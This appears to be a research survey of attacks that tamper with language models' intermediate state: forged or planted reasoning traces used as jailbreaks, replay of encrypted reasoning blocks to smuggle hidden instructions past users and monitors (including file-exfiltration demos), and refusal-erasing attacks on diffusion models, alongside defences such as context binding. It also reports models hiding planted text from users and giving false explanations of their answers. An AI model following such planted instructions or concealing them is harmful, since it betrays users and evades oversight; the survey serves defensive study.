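| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 78% | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 19% | 65% | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The plan had essentially no effect by itself. Adding it to a forced opening made both vulnerable models more compliant, and with the generic opening it more than tripled DeepSeek's compliance rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every version, although it partly complied with 8% of requests when given both the plan and the generic opening.

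Only DeepSeek's API let customers edit the reasoning in a separate field. For Gemini and Claude, the researchers wrote a fake block of reasoning at the start of the visible answer. The increase for Gemini shows that an attacker may not need access to the real reasoning field. But Claude's results don't show how it would respond if its actual reasoning were edited.

Brůna and colleagues think the plan failed because it ended with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal. The forced openings stopped mid-sentence, which made a compliant continuation much more likely. Vega and colleagues' greater success with unfinished sentences fits this explanation, but a proper test would need to stop the planted reasoning mid-sentence and try a forced opening that ends with a full stop.

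Hostile reasoning can work without a forced answer if the attacker writes it differently. The FAR.AI researchers had already succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B by imitating its style of reasoning. In *BrainwashedLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) automated the writing by training Qwen3-8B to produce reasoning about harmful requests, rewarding it for leaving out refusals and safety warnings. They then planted this reasoning in four larger models, without using those models' responses to improve the attack.

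The researchers gave each attack five tries and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed.

| Model | Request alone | With planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% |
| Magistral-Small | 22% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% |

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Brůna and colleagues. The four models were already easier targets, and five tries gave the attack more chances than one. The classifiers also read everything the model wrote after the planted text, which could include harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. Still, the training removed much of the language models use to reconsider a request, and the experiments with paraphrased mathematics suggest that this language matters.

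### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Editing a trace can change the answer only if the model uses the trace. The effect is large for some ordinary questions. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers planted a sentence in the trace with an instruction to leave this item out and a reason for doing so.

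Without the planted sentence, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. A planted sentence giving a mild reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name in propaganda, reduced this to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 7% for Qwen3-235B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. An extreme reason, hatred of humans, reduced it to 26%, 8% and 8%, respectively.

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models rarely mentioned the extreme reason. DeepSeek-R1 did so 5% of the time, Qwen3-235B 18% and Qwen3-8B 1%. They gave the mild reason more often, with Qwen3-235B doing so 71% of the time. In most other cases they offered an explanation unrelated to the planted sentence, such as wanting a wider range of scientific fields. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore a poor way to detect edits to its reasoning.

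Leaving Einstein off a list is harmless, however, and models may use their reasoning differently when deciding whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that four open-weight models had often largely made this decision before writing any visible reasoning. A simple classifier predicted refusals from the activations at the first token of the trace. Its balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliant answers equally, was 76–88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

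The researchers also cut traces short at different points and sampled eight final answers from each partial trace. If q is the share of these answers that are refusals, their measure of how undecided the model still is can be written as

V = 4q(1 − q)

V is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all or none of them are. The average V was below 0.2 even with only the first 20% of the trace. For a single partial trace, a V of 0.2 would mean about 95% of the answers had the same outcome.

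If the request has already determined the outcome, adding a hostile plan may change little. This could help explain why the plans used by Brůna and colleagues failed without a forced opening. But Ri and colleagues studied traces that the models wrote themselves. An attacker can plant reasoning that the model would almost never produce, so a forged trace might still change an outcome that is stable in normal use.

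A small edit may also fail because the rest of the trace still supports the original answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with agents that had to decide whether to move a log file based on whether it was locked. After an agent finished reasoning, the researchers changed a statement about the file's status. For Qwen3-8B, changing "locked" to "unlocked" made the command to move the file about 67 times more likely, but the agent still never chose it. Across all the tests, with two models and edits in both directions, the agent's decision changed in only one case.

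One edited trace listed the file as unlocked, but later contained an instruction not to touch it and a statement that another file was the only unlocked one. The edit had shifted the model's internal estimate of whether the file was locked without changing the plan. To change what an agent does, an attacker may therefore have to rewrite the conclusion as well as the facts, or edit the trace before the agent has formed a plan.

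### Forging reasoning without access to the trace

Some services hide the model's reasoning or don't let customers edit it, but an attacker may still be able to put text that sounds like that reasoning in an ordinary message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), shows that models can treat such text as their own reasoning, which makes this attack a borderline case of state tampering.

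The researchers sent six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests, each followed by forged reasoning that justified an answer. Without the forged reasoning, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time, even with standard jailbreaks. With it, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, and 17–52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%).

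The style of the forged reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Rewording it to remove the model's characteristic phrasing, while keeping the argument, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

To find out how a model identifies its own reasoning, Ye and colleagues trained a classifier on GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The training examples placed identical web text inside the markers for different roles, so the classifier could learn to tell the roles apart only from the markers. When applied to a short conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the model's reasoning, on average, an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labeled the entire conversation as the user's. In this test, the model's internal representation of whose text it was processing depended almost entirely on style.

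Markers can matter more in other models. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid forged reasoning in a business document and asked an agent to summarise it. The attack counted as a success only if the agent completed one of two harmful tasks: giving an attacker access to its computer, or adding a backdoor to a software project. When the researchers wrote the instructions as an ordinary user message, the attack failed in all 400 runs.

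They then used text from the reasoning that MiniMax-M2.5 had produced when openly asked to do the same tasks. When this text was placed inside reasoning markers, it made MiniMax give the attacker access in 42% of runs and add the backdoor in 50%. Without the markers, the rates were 8% and 10%. The equivalent attack on GLM-5.2, using that model's own reasoning and markers, succeeded in 16% of runs for the first task and none for the second.

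This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the copied reasoning also contained the model's own plan for completing the task. Illendula and colleagues suggest separating the two by presenting the same plan in different styles. Their results still show that removing reasoning markers from documents is an incomplete defence.

The forged reasoning was also harder for users to discover. The agents almost always warned users about the ordinary instructions, but when MiniMax read forged reasoning in its own style inside markers, about 70% of its final replies didn't mention the hidden text.

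### Can models tell that someone has edited their reasoning?

A model that could recognise an edit might discard the altered text and start again. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this ability in four large open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They edited half of the traces, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. Edits ranged from adding an irrelevant step to replacing the whole trace with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

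The models usually did only modestly better than chance, and often not by a statistically significant margin. This was true even in some tests where the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. The researchers had also warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. Without that warning, the models performed at chance.

Even when told that an edit had been made and what type it was, the models often failed to find it. On one set of questions, they found an irrelevant added step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time.

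The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were looking for anything odd in the reasoning, with no special knowledge of how they would have written it. Irrelevant steps are easier to notice than competent paraphrases, whichever model wrote the trace. However, the comparison reported in most detail used 200 questions, so a difference of less than about ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. The models could still have been slightly better at detecting changes to their own traces.

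*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a possible reason why models miss plausible edits. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that left the topic open, wrote the start of its answer on a particular topic, and asked whether that text had been planted. The model could often tell, but it stopped reporting the planted text when they altered the attention cache so that the prompt appeared to call for that topic. They could also make it falsely report planted text by creating a mismatch between the cached prompt and an answer it had written itself. The model seems to have compared the answer with its earlier prediction of what it would write. If reasoning models make a similar comparison, a forged trace that suits the question would be hard for them to detect.

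A model can also react to an edit without recognising it. When Cetoli replaced words during generation, all 19 models assigned lower probabilities, on average, to the words they wrote next. The geometric mean probability was about 6–42% lower than in a normal answer, depending on the model. But GPT-OSS-20B, the most strongly affected model, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was much less affected, did so in 46%.

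Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing planted text and resisting it. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 49% of the tests with planted reasoning. In about half of those cases, it said the planted text was its own when asked. In another 11% of tests, it recognised that the text wasn't its own but followed it anyway.

Rewriting the planted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended mainly on whether the text contradicted what the model would normally choose. An attacker who copies the target's style may therefore avoid detection without making the model more likely to comply.

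Some apparent detection also relied on formatting artifacts that a real attacker might not leave. In one test, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it denied writing the messages.

Warning models about planted text made them better at detecting and resisting it, but also made them disown more of their own text. An agent that relied on such warnings could discard good work. Without a prompt to look for tampering, the models almost never mentioned it. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever volunteered that an earlier reply wasn't theirs.

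## Does encrypting the reasoning trace prevent tampering?

Models rarely notice edits to their reasoning, so a provider that wants to prevent them has to check for edits outside the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the reasoning before they send it to the customer, which stops the customer from rewriting it. But in 2026, researchers found that customers could still move genuine encrypted reasoning into another conversation, and that it could carry an attacker's instructions.

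### How a sealed block works

Encryption makes a message unreadable without a secret key, but it doesn't always prevent tampering. With some methods, flipping one bit of the ciphertext (the encrypted message) flips the matching bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker who can guess part of the message can change that part without the key.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext. To seal a piece of reasoning r, the provider's server uses its key K to compute

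(c, t) = Seal(K, n, a, r)

Here c is the ciphertext, t is the tag, n is a number that the server uses only once, and a is information that the provider wants to protect from changes but doesn't need to hide, such as the model's name. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag from K, n, a and c, and rejects the block if the result differs from t. An attacker without the key would have to guess the tag, and a typical 128-bit tag has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

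Providers hide reasoning largely to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model to imitate the provider's (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). The tag also stops customers from steering a model with altered reasoning.

A provider could store the reasoning instead of sending it out. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* (June 2026), developers can either let OpenAI store the conversation and send only the ID of the previous response, or use a stateless mode, in which they keep the encrypted reasoning and return it with the next request. Organisations that don't allow OpenAI to retain their data have to use the stateless mode.

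### Replaying a genuine block

The tag protects only the information that went into it. If that information doesn't include the account or the conversation, a block from one conversation will pass the check in any other. Sending an unaltered block back somewhere other than where the model produced it is called replay.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tried altering and replaying encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' systems returned an error when Green changed any of the ciphertext, but they accepted unaltered blocks sent out of order, in a different conversation or from a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks that a different model had written, while Anthropic was more restrictive.

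Green inferred that each company was probably using one key to encrypt all its customers' reasoning. With a separate key for each account, replaying one account's block in another would have failed automatically. A company can also prevent this replay with a shared key, but only if its server checks which account a block came from.

A server can accept a block without it affecting the answer, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one conversation, and when Green used another account to replay the block, the model produced the same number unprompted.

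This creates a risk for companies that build chat services on these APIs. Green warned that if a company's software lets visitors insert structured data into a conversation, a visitor could add an encrypted block from elsewhere. The model might then treat the block as its own earlier reasoning, and the company couldn't read it.

Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replay, but might add a warning to its documentation for developers.

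Some OpenAI customers had already run into a check on where a block came from. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM, software that can spread requests across several accounts. In February, follow-up requests failed with an error about mismatched organisation IDs when LiteLLM sent them to an account in a different organisation from the one that had produced the reasoning. In *Codex App*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of its coding tool reported the same error after switching accounts partway through a session.

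These reports conflict with the replays between accounts that succeeded later in the year. OpenAI may have applied the check only to some accounts or some kinds of request. The error also doesn't show how many keys OpenAI used. Kankute and colleagues took it to mean that each organisation had its own key, but a server with one shared key could produce the same error by checking an ID stored in the block.

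### Carrying a hidden instruction into another conversation

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested replay at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three accepted blocks from other conversations and other users. Every Gemini model tested could read every other's reasoning. The same was true of the Claude models, except that no other model could read Claude Fable 5's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all the earlier models tested, but the earlier models could not read blocks from GPT-5.6.

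The position where an attacker could place the block also varied by model. All the GPT and Gemini models in the study, and the Claude 4.5 models, accepted it in the turn they were about to write, then went straight from the replayed reasoning to the visible answer, much as they would continue a prefill. Models that keep their reasoning from earlier turns, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series, could also read a block placed further back in the conversation.

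The researchers used replay to plant an instruction that the victim couldn't see. They couldn't write the sealed reasoning themselves, so they had o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, write it. They told it to always back up PowerPoint files to a particular website, and kept the sealed block containing its reasoning about that instruction. They then put the block into a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, and asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

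The researchers repeated the attack on a long-running agent. People sometimes publish the full record of an agent's run so that others can continue it without paying to repeat the earlier steps. The researchers inserted a block near the end of a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 was doing AI research. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the block after reading an instruction to log the agent's research methods and upload the log. When Opus 4.7 continued the run, it uploaded the log after every change. Neither a user who picked up the run nor a monitor that saw only the visible text could have read the instruction.

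The seal therefore limits the attacker's choice of state without removing it. The attacker can't write any s′ₖ they like, but they can use anything that one of the provider's models writes in response to their own prompt, x′:

s′ₖ ~ F(s, x′)

Here s is the state of the attacker's own conversation. The attacker can choose the most compliant model and keep trying in private. If a model wrote a usable reasoning block only 2% of the time, 200 independent tries would give the attacker a 98% chance of getting at least one.

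Both attacks were demonstrations, and Panfilov and colleagues don't give success rates for them. They also didn't test the same instructions in visible text, so it isn't clear how much putting them in the hidden reasoning helped. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, writes that models seem much more likely to follow instructions that reach their reasoning. That fits Ye and colleagues' success with forged reasoning in ordinary messages.

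The researchers also used replay to get weaker models to reveal hidden reasoning that stronger models had written, including reasoning in agent logs that other people had posted online. Of 6,708 published sessions, 4.9% had at least one sensitive item, such as a password or a personal email address, in their hidden reasoning.

The researchers reported the attacks to the providers before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. This is good evidence that the providers blocked the methods the researchers had used, but weaker evidence that they stopped replay altogether. A provider could, for instance, train its weaker models not to reveal reasoning while still accepting some replayed blocks.

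### Which fix stops which replay?

Context binding ties a block to the place where the model produced it. The server includes the account, the model or the conversation in *a* in the sealing formula. When the block comes back, the server fills in *a* again from the new request. If the block has moved, the tag won't match, so the server can detect the replay without having stored anything.

The table shows which kinds of replay each fix would stop by itself.

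| Fix | Into another conversation | Into another account | Into another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store reasoning on the server and give the customer an ID | Yes, if the server ties the ID to the conversation | Yes, if the server ties the ID to the account | Yes, if the server ties the ID to the model |
| Bind to the account | No | Yes | No |
| Bind to the model | No | No | Yes |
| Bind to the exact preceding conversation | Yes | Not if the attacker copies the whole conversation | Not if the attacker copies the whole conversation |

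Panfilov and colleagues argue that storing the reasoning on the server prevents replay because the customer no longer holds it. But a customer could still reuse the ID of stored reasoning from one conversation in another, so the server has to check that each ID belongs to the conversation it is sent in. Storage also costs the provider more and doesn't suit customers who need the provider to retain no data.

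Binding a block to the whole preceding conversation gets in the way of developers who have good reasons to edit the history, or to branch it and try alternatives. As a compromise, the researchers suggest linking each block to the one before it. Leaving out two random values that they add for security, the protected information in the next block would be

aₙ₊₁ = H(account ∥ conversation ∥ H(rₙ))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ∥ joins pieces of text. An attacker could no longer replay one block by itself, because the check would also need the block before it. If the server kept some extra records, developers could still remove old turns or branch a conversation. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could get past the links by replaying an entire conversation in order.

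They also suggest never accepting the same block twice. This would be difficult with a stateless API, where customers normally send the earlier blocks back with every request. The server would need to record which blocks it had already seen and distinguish an ordinary resend from a replay.

None of these methods protects blocks a provider has already sent. For those, the provider has to stop accepting the old key, which also removes the reasoning from any old conversation a customer wants to resume.

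### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic's main form of context binding is called preserved thinking. A reasoning block is valid only if the standing instructions, the tools and all the earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has set the server to drop the affected blocks. For some models, Anthropic also ties blocks to the account that produced them.

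The rules depend on the model and on when the customer opened the account.

| Model | Checks earlier conversation, accounts from before 31 August 2026 | Checks earlier conversation, newer accounts | Ties blocks to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | No |

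Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, since a customer could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to reveal the reasoning inside it. It started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there, some of it from operations with thousands of fake accounts.

Tying blocks to an account also protects private information in shared or leaked transcripts, and makes it harder for distillers to carry on from a new account after a ban. If a block comes from an unrelated account, the server drops it and continues without an error. Accounts within the same organisation count as linked, so a company's employees can still share work.

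Anthropic's rules about switching models are better suited to keeping reasoning hidden than to preventing tampering. According to Anthropic, older models such as Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 can't read blocks from the newest ones, which stops an attacker from using a weaker model to reveal a stronger one's reasoning. But every Claude model can read blocks from those older models. Both hidden-instruction attacks passed a block from a weaker model to a stronger one, so these rules wouldn't stop that kind of attack, and the defence would depend on the other checks.

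Preserved thinking also only partly protects the visible conversation. If an attacker edits a company's stored chats, the check will detect the change only if a later reasoning block is still there, and the attacker can usually delete the later blocks too. Claude would then continue from the altered conversation without the deleted reasoning.

Honest developers can now run into errors too, if their software rewrites the history. They can avoid the error by having the server drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then have to repeat the work and produce much more text, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. Anthropic's longer-term replacements include a service that summarises older turns on the server and leaves recent ones unchanged.

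Companies that pass requests on to Claude have had to explain these changes to their own customers. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, recommends temporary system messages instead of inserted reminders in its migration checklist for Fable 5.1. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the server reuse more of its earlier computation, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

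### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI's server can now drop a block of reasoning that a developer sends back, so that the model never receives it, and tell the developer, as Anthropic's does. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a November 2026 page of its API reference, includes a field in each response for "Reasoning inputs withheld from the model", with a reason for each one.

It is less clear which replays OpenAI stops. Between June and early November, OpenAI announced no new measures in its *Changelog* (2026) to bind reasoning blocks to accounts, models or conversations. It did announce "persisted reasoning" for the GPT-5.6 models in July, around the time Panfilov and colleagues found that these models could read replayed blocks in earlier turns. The main public evidence of a fix is still that the researchers' attacks no longer work.

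Google calls its encrypted reasoning a thought signature. The late-August version of Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return each signature exactly as received. But for Gemini 3 models, the server strictly enforces this only for tool calls in the current turn. It doesn't validate earlier turns, and developers can leave the signature off an ordinary text answer without causing an error.

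Google also provides a placeholder that skips the check on tool calls. It is meant for calls made by the developer's own software and for conversations that came from a model that doesn't use signatures. A customer can also use it to add a tool call that Gemini never made, though Google strongly discourages this. This lets the customer change the model's record of its own actions, but not forge its hidden reasoning.

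The guide doesn't describe any binding to an account or conversation. As with OpenAI, the best evidence that Google has dealt with the published attacks is that the researchers could not repeat them.

### A valid seal doesn't make the reasoning sound

Even if the encryption scheme is perfect, passing every check shows only that the provider's model wrote the reasoning block in this account and this conversation. The reasoning could still be wrong or contain an attacker's instruction, because the model may have been working from malicious input.

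Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the user's files, and its reasoning now includes a plan to upload them at the end of the task. The server seals this reasoning correctly, and the sealed reasoning passes every check on the next turn. The attacker has influenced the agent's intermediate state without forging or replaying anything.

In the two attacks by Panfilov and colleagues, o4-mini and Haiku 4.5 first wrote harmful reasoning in response to an instruction, and their providers sealed it as usual. Context binding would have stopped the researchers from moving the sealed blocks into another conversation, but not from getting the models to write them.

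Binding still makes the attack harder. Without replay, the attacker has to get hostile text into the victim's own conversation, where a filter or the user may notice it. The attacker also can no longer choose a weaker model and try hundreds of times in private. In the earlier example, an attacker with only one attempt would succeed 2% of the time instead of 98%.

The check on earlier messages can also help developers clean up after an attack. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every block of reasoning that came after it. Otherwise, reasoning influenced by a malicious web page could remain after the developer deletes the page. Where preserved thinking applies, that mistake causes an error or makes the server drop the affected blocks.

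Some providers show users a summary instead of the reasoning trace, but users can't reliably find bad reasoning by reading it. Panfilov and colleagues recovered Opus 4.8's reasoning on a geometry problem and found that the model began by recalling the answer, although in the summary it appeared to work through the problem step by step.

A provider could prevent tampering without hiding the reasoning by sending readable text with a tag that reveals any changes. Customers could then check the text for planted instructions. But competitors could copy the reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues suggest considering readable reasoning only for older models. The provider could instead discard the reasoning after each answer, which leaves no block to replay. However, an agent would lose its earlier reasoning between turns, and anything harmful already in its visible answers or notes would remain.

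## Can a diffusion language model be redirected between denoising steps?

The models in the earlier sections write from left to right, so an attacker can only add to or edit what comes before the next word. A masked diffusion language model works on its whole answer at once. An attacker with access to the unfinished answer can insert words in the middle or erase a refusal the model has already written.

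Most of the research uses three open-weight model families, LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, in versions with 7–8 billion parameters. The results may not apply to commercial diffusion models such as Google's Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs' Mercury 2.

### How the blanks fill in

The model starts with the request and a row of blanks, called masks, where the answer will go. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, using the request and any words already filled in on either side. The software commits some of these predictions, usually the ones the model is most confident about, and turns the rest back into blanks. Committed words normally stay unchanged until the end.

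In this invented example, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer has six positions, and the software commits two words per step.

| Step | The model's full prediction | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city of France is Paris | □ □ □ France □ Paris |
| 2 | The capital of France is Paris | □ capital of France □ Paris |
| 3 | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Paris |

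The model could replace its first guess, "city", because the software hadn't committed it. Suppose someone changes "Paris" to "Lyon" after step 2. The model can't change it back, but it can still fill the fifth position with "isn't" and produce a true sentence. Similarly, a safe model would need to use the positions still open in a harmful draft to make the finished text harmless.

If y is the model's full prediction and sₜ is the row after step t, each step consists of

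y ~ P(· | x, sₜ), then sₜ₊₁ = Commit(sₜ, y)

Like other intermediate states, the row doesn't record who wrote each part of it.

Safety training is shallow in diffusion language models too, but its effect is concentrated in the first denoising steps, whichever part of the text those steps fill in. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison of safety-trained and base models, using LLaDA and 150 harmful requests. The two versions' predictions differed strongly when they began filling in a harmful answer, then quickly converged. This happened whether they filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random.

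### Putting the blanks in the prompt

An attacker can exploit this without interfering with the run. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIJA, an attack that sends the harmful request unchanged, followed by an outline of an answer, written by another language model, with blanks where the harmful details would go. The target model can't change the text around the blanks, and a refusal rarely fits in them.

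On the HarmBench requests, a trained classifier judged DIJA successful 47–61% of the time across four models, compared with 0–29% for the plain requests. Dream had the lowest rate on plain requests, 0%, but DIJA raised it to 60.5%. A search for refusal phrases would have put DIJA's success at 98–99%, so many answers contained no refusal but were not harmful enough to count as successes under the classifier. The number of blanks in each gap also mattered, because about ten left the model little room for harmful detail, and with fifty it often drifted into irrelevant text.

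Researchers disagree about whether DIJA attacks the input or the intermediate state. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) classifies it as an input attack, while *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) lists it among attacks that intervene in denoising. Jeung and colleagues compare it to attacking a run that is already several steps in. All of these descriptions are reasonable, because the model processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence, and the attacker's outline works like a set of committed tokens. The attacker chooses the starting state but can't change it later.

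Later versions have improved the outlines. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of outline structures and adds new ones that work. For each request, it chooses between structures with a good record and ones it has rarely tried. The attack succeeded 79.3% of the time on average across five models and three sets of requests, beating DIJA by 7–15 percentage points depending on the set.

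The latest version doesn't use designed outlines. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, first jailbreak an ordinary language model to get a harmful answer. They then blank out four of every five tokens at regular intervals, have another model blank out any harmful words still visible, and ask the diffusion model to fill in the blanks. This succeeded on 61–77% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model.

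However, the attacker in that experiment already had a harmful answer, written by a 7-billion-parameter model about as large as the targets. As with a deep prefill, the attack is most useful when the target can provide information that the drafting model can't. The results do show that safety training doesn't stop the targets from completing the text.

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports that denoising gradually suppresses unsafe text, which makes diffusion models more resistant to jailbreaks written for ordinary models. But an attacker can get past this protection without using blanks in the prompt, by nesting the request inside a longer context.

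### Planting a single word

Yamabe and Sakuma designed an "anchoring attack" to measure what a change partway through a run can do. They gave the model 128 blanks and 128 steps, so it committed about one token per step. At a chosen step, they replaced the model's full prediction with a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The software then turned most of that answer back into blanks, as it does in any run, and the model continued from what was left.

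When they did this at the first step, about one token of the harmful answer remained, at a random position. The attack success rate on LLaDA still rose from 2% to 21%, as judged by GPT-4o on 100 requests, and averaged 17% in a later set of three runs. By step 16, when the attacker had supplied about an eighth of the answer, the success rate was above 80% on all three models tested. Yamabe and Sakuma call this weakness the priming vulnerability.

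Unlike the weakness that prefills exploit, this one doesn't require the planted word to come first. A word from the middle of a harmful answer implies that the surrounding text complies with the request, so the model fills the blanks on both sides to match.

Yamabe and Sakuma then tried to get the same effect by changing only the prompt. They adapted GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely when added to a request. An attacker can calculate how likely the answer is with an ordinary model, but this calculation is impractical with a diffusion model because it can reach the same answer by filling the blanks in an enormous number of orders.

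They solved this by maximising the answer's probability in the model's first prediction, when every position is still blank. If the answer's probability never falls below this initial value later in the run, the initial value is a lower bound on the probability that the model ends up with that answer. The method succeeded on 58% of requests with LLaDA and took about 12 minutes per request, compared with 20% and more than four hours when they estimated the probability by sampling different orders. The search requires the model's weights, but the finished attack is just a prompt.

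### Erasing a refusal

Singh's attack, TrajHijack, removes tokens that the model has already committed. In the main experiment, LLaDA-8B filled 128 positions in 64 steps. It usually started to refuse early, and by step 16 had committed an average of 8.5 refusal tokens. Singh then reset the first 20 positions to blanks, began the response with a phrase of up to 12 tokens agreeing to the request, and let the run continue.

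The attack succeeded on 76.1% of 159 HarmBench requests. A success was an answer that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. The attack did about as well on LLaDA-1.5 (74.2%), which was further trained on human preferences between answers, and on Dream (81.8%).

Neither half of the attack was effective by itself. Erasing the refusal without adding the phrase succeeded on 4.4% of requests. The prompt still contained the harmful request and nothing pushed the model towards compliance, so it usually refused again. Only 3.2% of the tokens differed from those in its normal answer.

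Adding the phrase without erasing anything else succeeded 5.7% of the time. According to Singh, refusal words remained just after the phrase, at positions 13–20, and contradicted it, so the model refused. Clearing those positions as well removed the contradiction. The model's average confidence in its top prediction was then 92%, compared with 62% when Singh only erased the refusal.

An attacker who can write to the row from the start has no refusal to erase. Jeung and colleagues got harmful answers from LLaDA to 69.6% of requests by forcing the opening of its answer. That figure comes from a different test, but it suggests that TrajHijack adds fairly little for an attacker with full control. TrajHijack is more useful to an attacker who gains access after the model has started to refuse.

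Singh also tried to strengthen the attack with optimisation, but this cut the success rate from 76.1% to 41.5%. The method learned adjustments to the model's word scores and applied them at every remaining step. To calculate the adjustments, Singh replaced the model's choice of a single word with a smooth blend of possible words.

The model still rarely refused, but its text was often incoherent. The inserted phrase had already fixed the opening, so almost all the optimiser's changes fell in the text after that phrase and disrupted the model's normal word choices. Larger adjustments damaged the text more. In a smaller test with shorter answers, the attack succeeded on 94% of requests without optimisation, 42% with small adjustments and 24% with the largest.

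Part of the problem was Singh's optimisation goal, which rewarded output for differing from a refusal, even if it was incoherent. Without that reward, success recovered to 72%. Singh tested only adjustments that stayed the same from step to step, so a better-designed optimiser might still help. Yamabe and Sakuma's search did help, but it changed the prompt, not the model's word scores.

### Two results for similar phrases

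Singh's paper reports two different success rates for what appears to be the same attack. In the main experiment, phrases that mention the topic of the request succeed 76.1% of the time on LLaDA-8B. In a later comparison of different phrases, topic-specific templates succeed only 27.7% of the time. Both tests use the same 159 requests, the same answer length and a 12-token limit on the phrase.

Singh notes that the templates can cut a topic short and leave awkward text, which could explain a low score. But according to an appendix, the phrases in the main experiment came from similar templates with the same limit. Singh also reports there that a single fallback template does about as well as the full set. In the comparison, the fallback scores 21.4%, close to 27.7% but far from 76.1%. The two tests may have used different versions of the templates, but Singh doesn't describe any difference.

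The attack can clearly work with a good phrase. Using a generic eight-token promise to help that didn't mention the topic, it succeeded on 95.0% of requests with LLaDA-8B, 92.5% with LLaDA-1.5 and 98.1% with Dream. But the 76.1% figure, which is the baseline for the claim that both halves of the attack are necessary, is hard to interpret. Singh doesn't report how well the generic phrase works when the refusal isn't erased. If it often succeeded alone, erasure would matter less than the main experiment suggests.

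### Training on partly harmful drafts

Ordinary safety training teaches a diffusion model to produce a safe answer from a row of blanks. As Yamabe and Sakuma point out, this doesn't guarantee safety from a tampered row s′ₖ, because

P(harmful answer | x, s′ₖ) > P(harmful answer | x, all blanks)

Training can make the right-hand side very small while the left-hand side stays large, so two defences train the model on rows that already contain harmful text.

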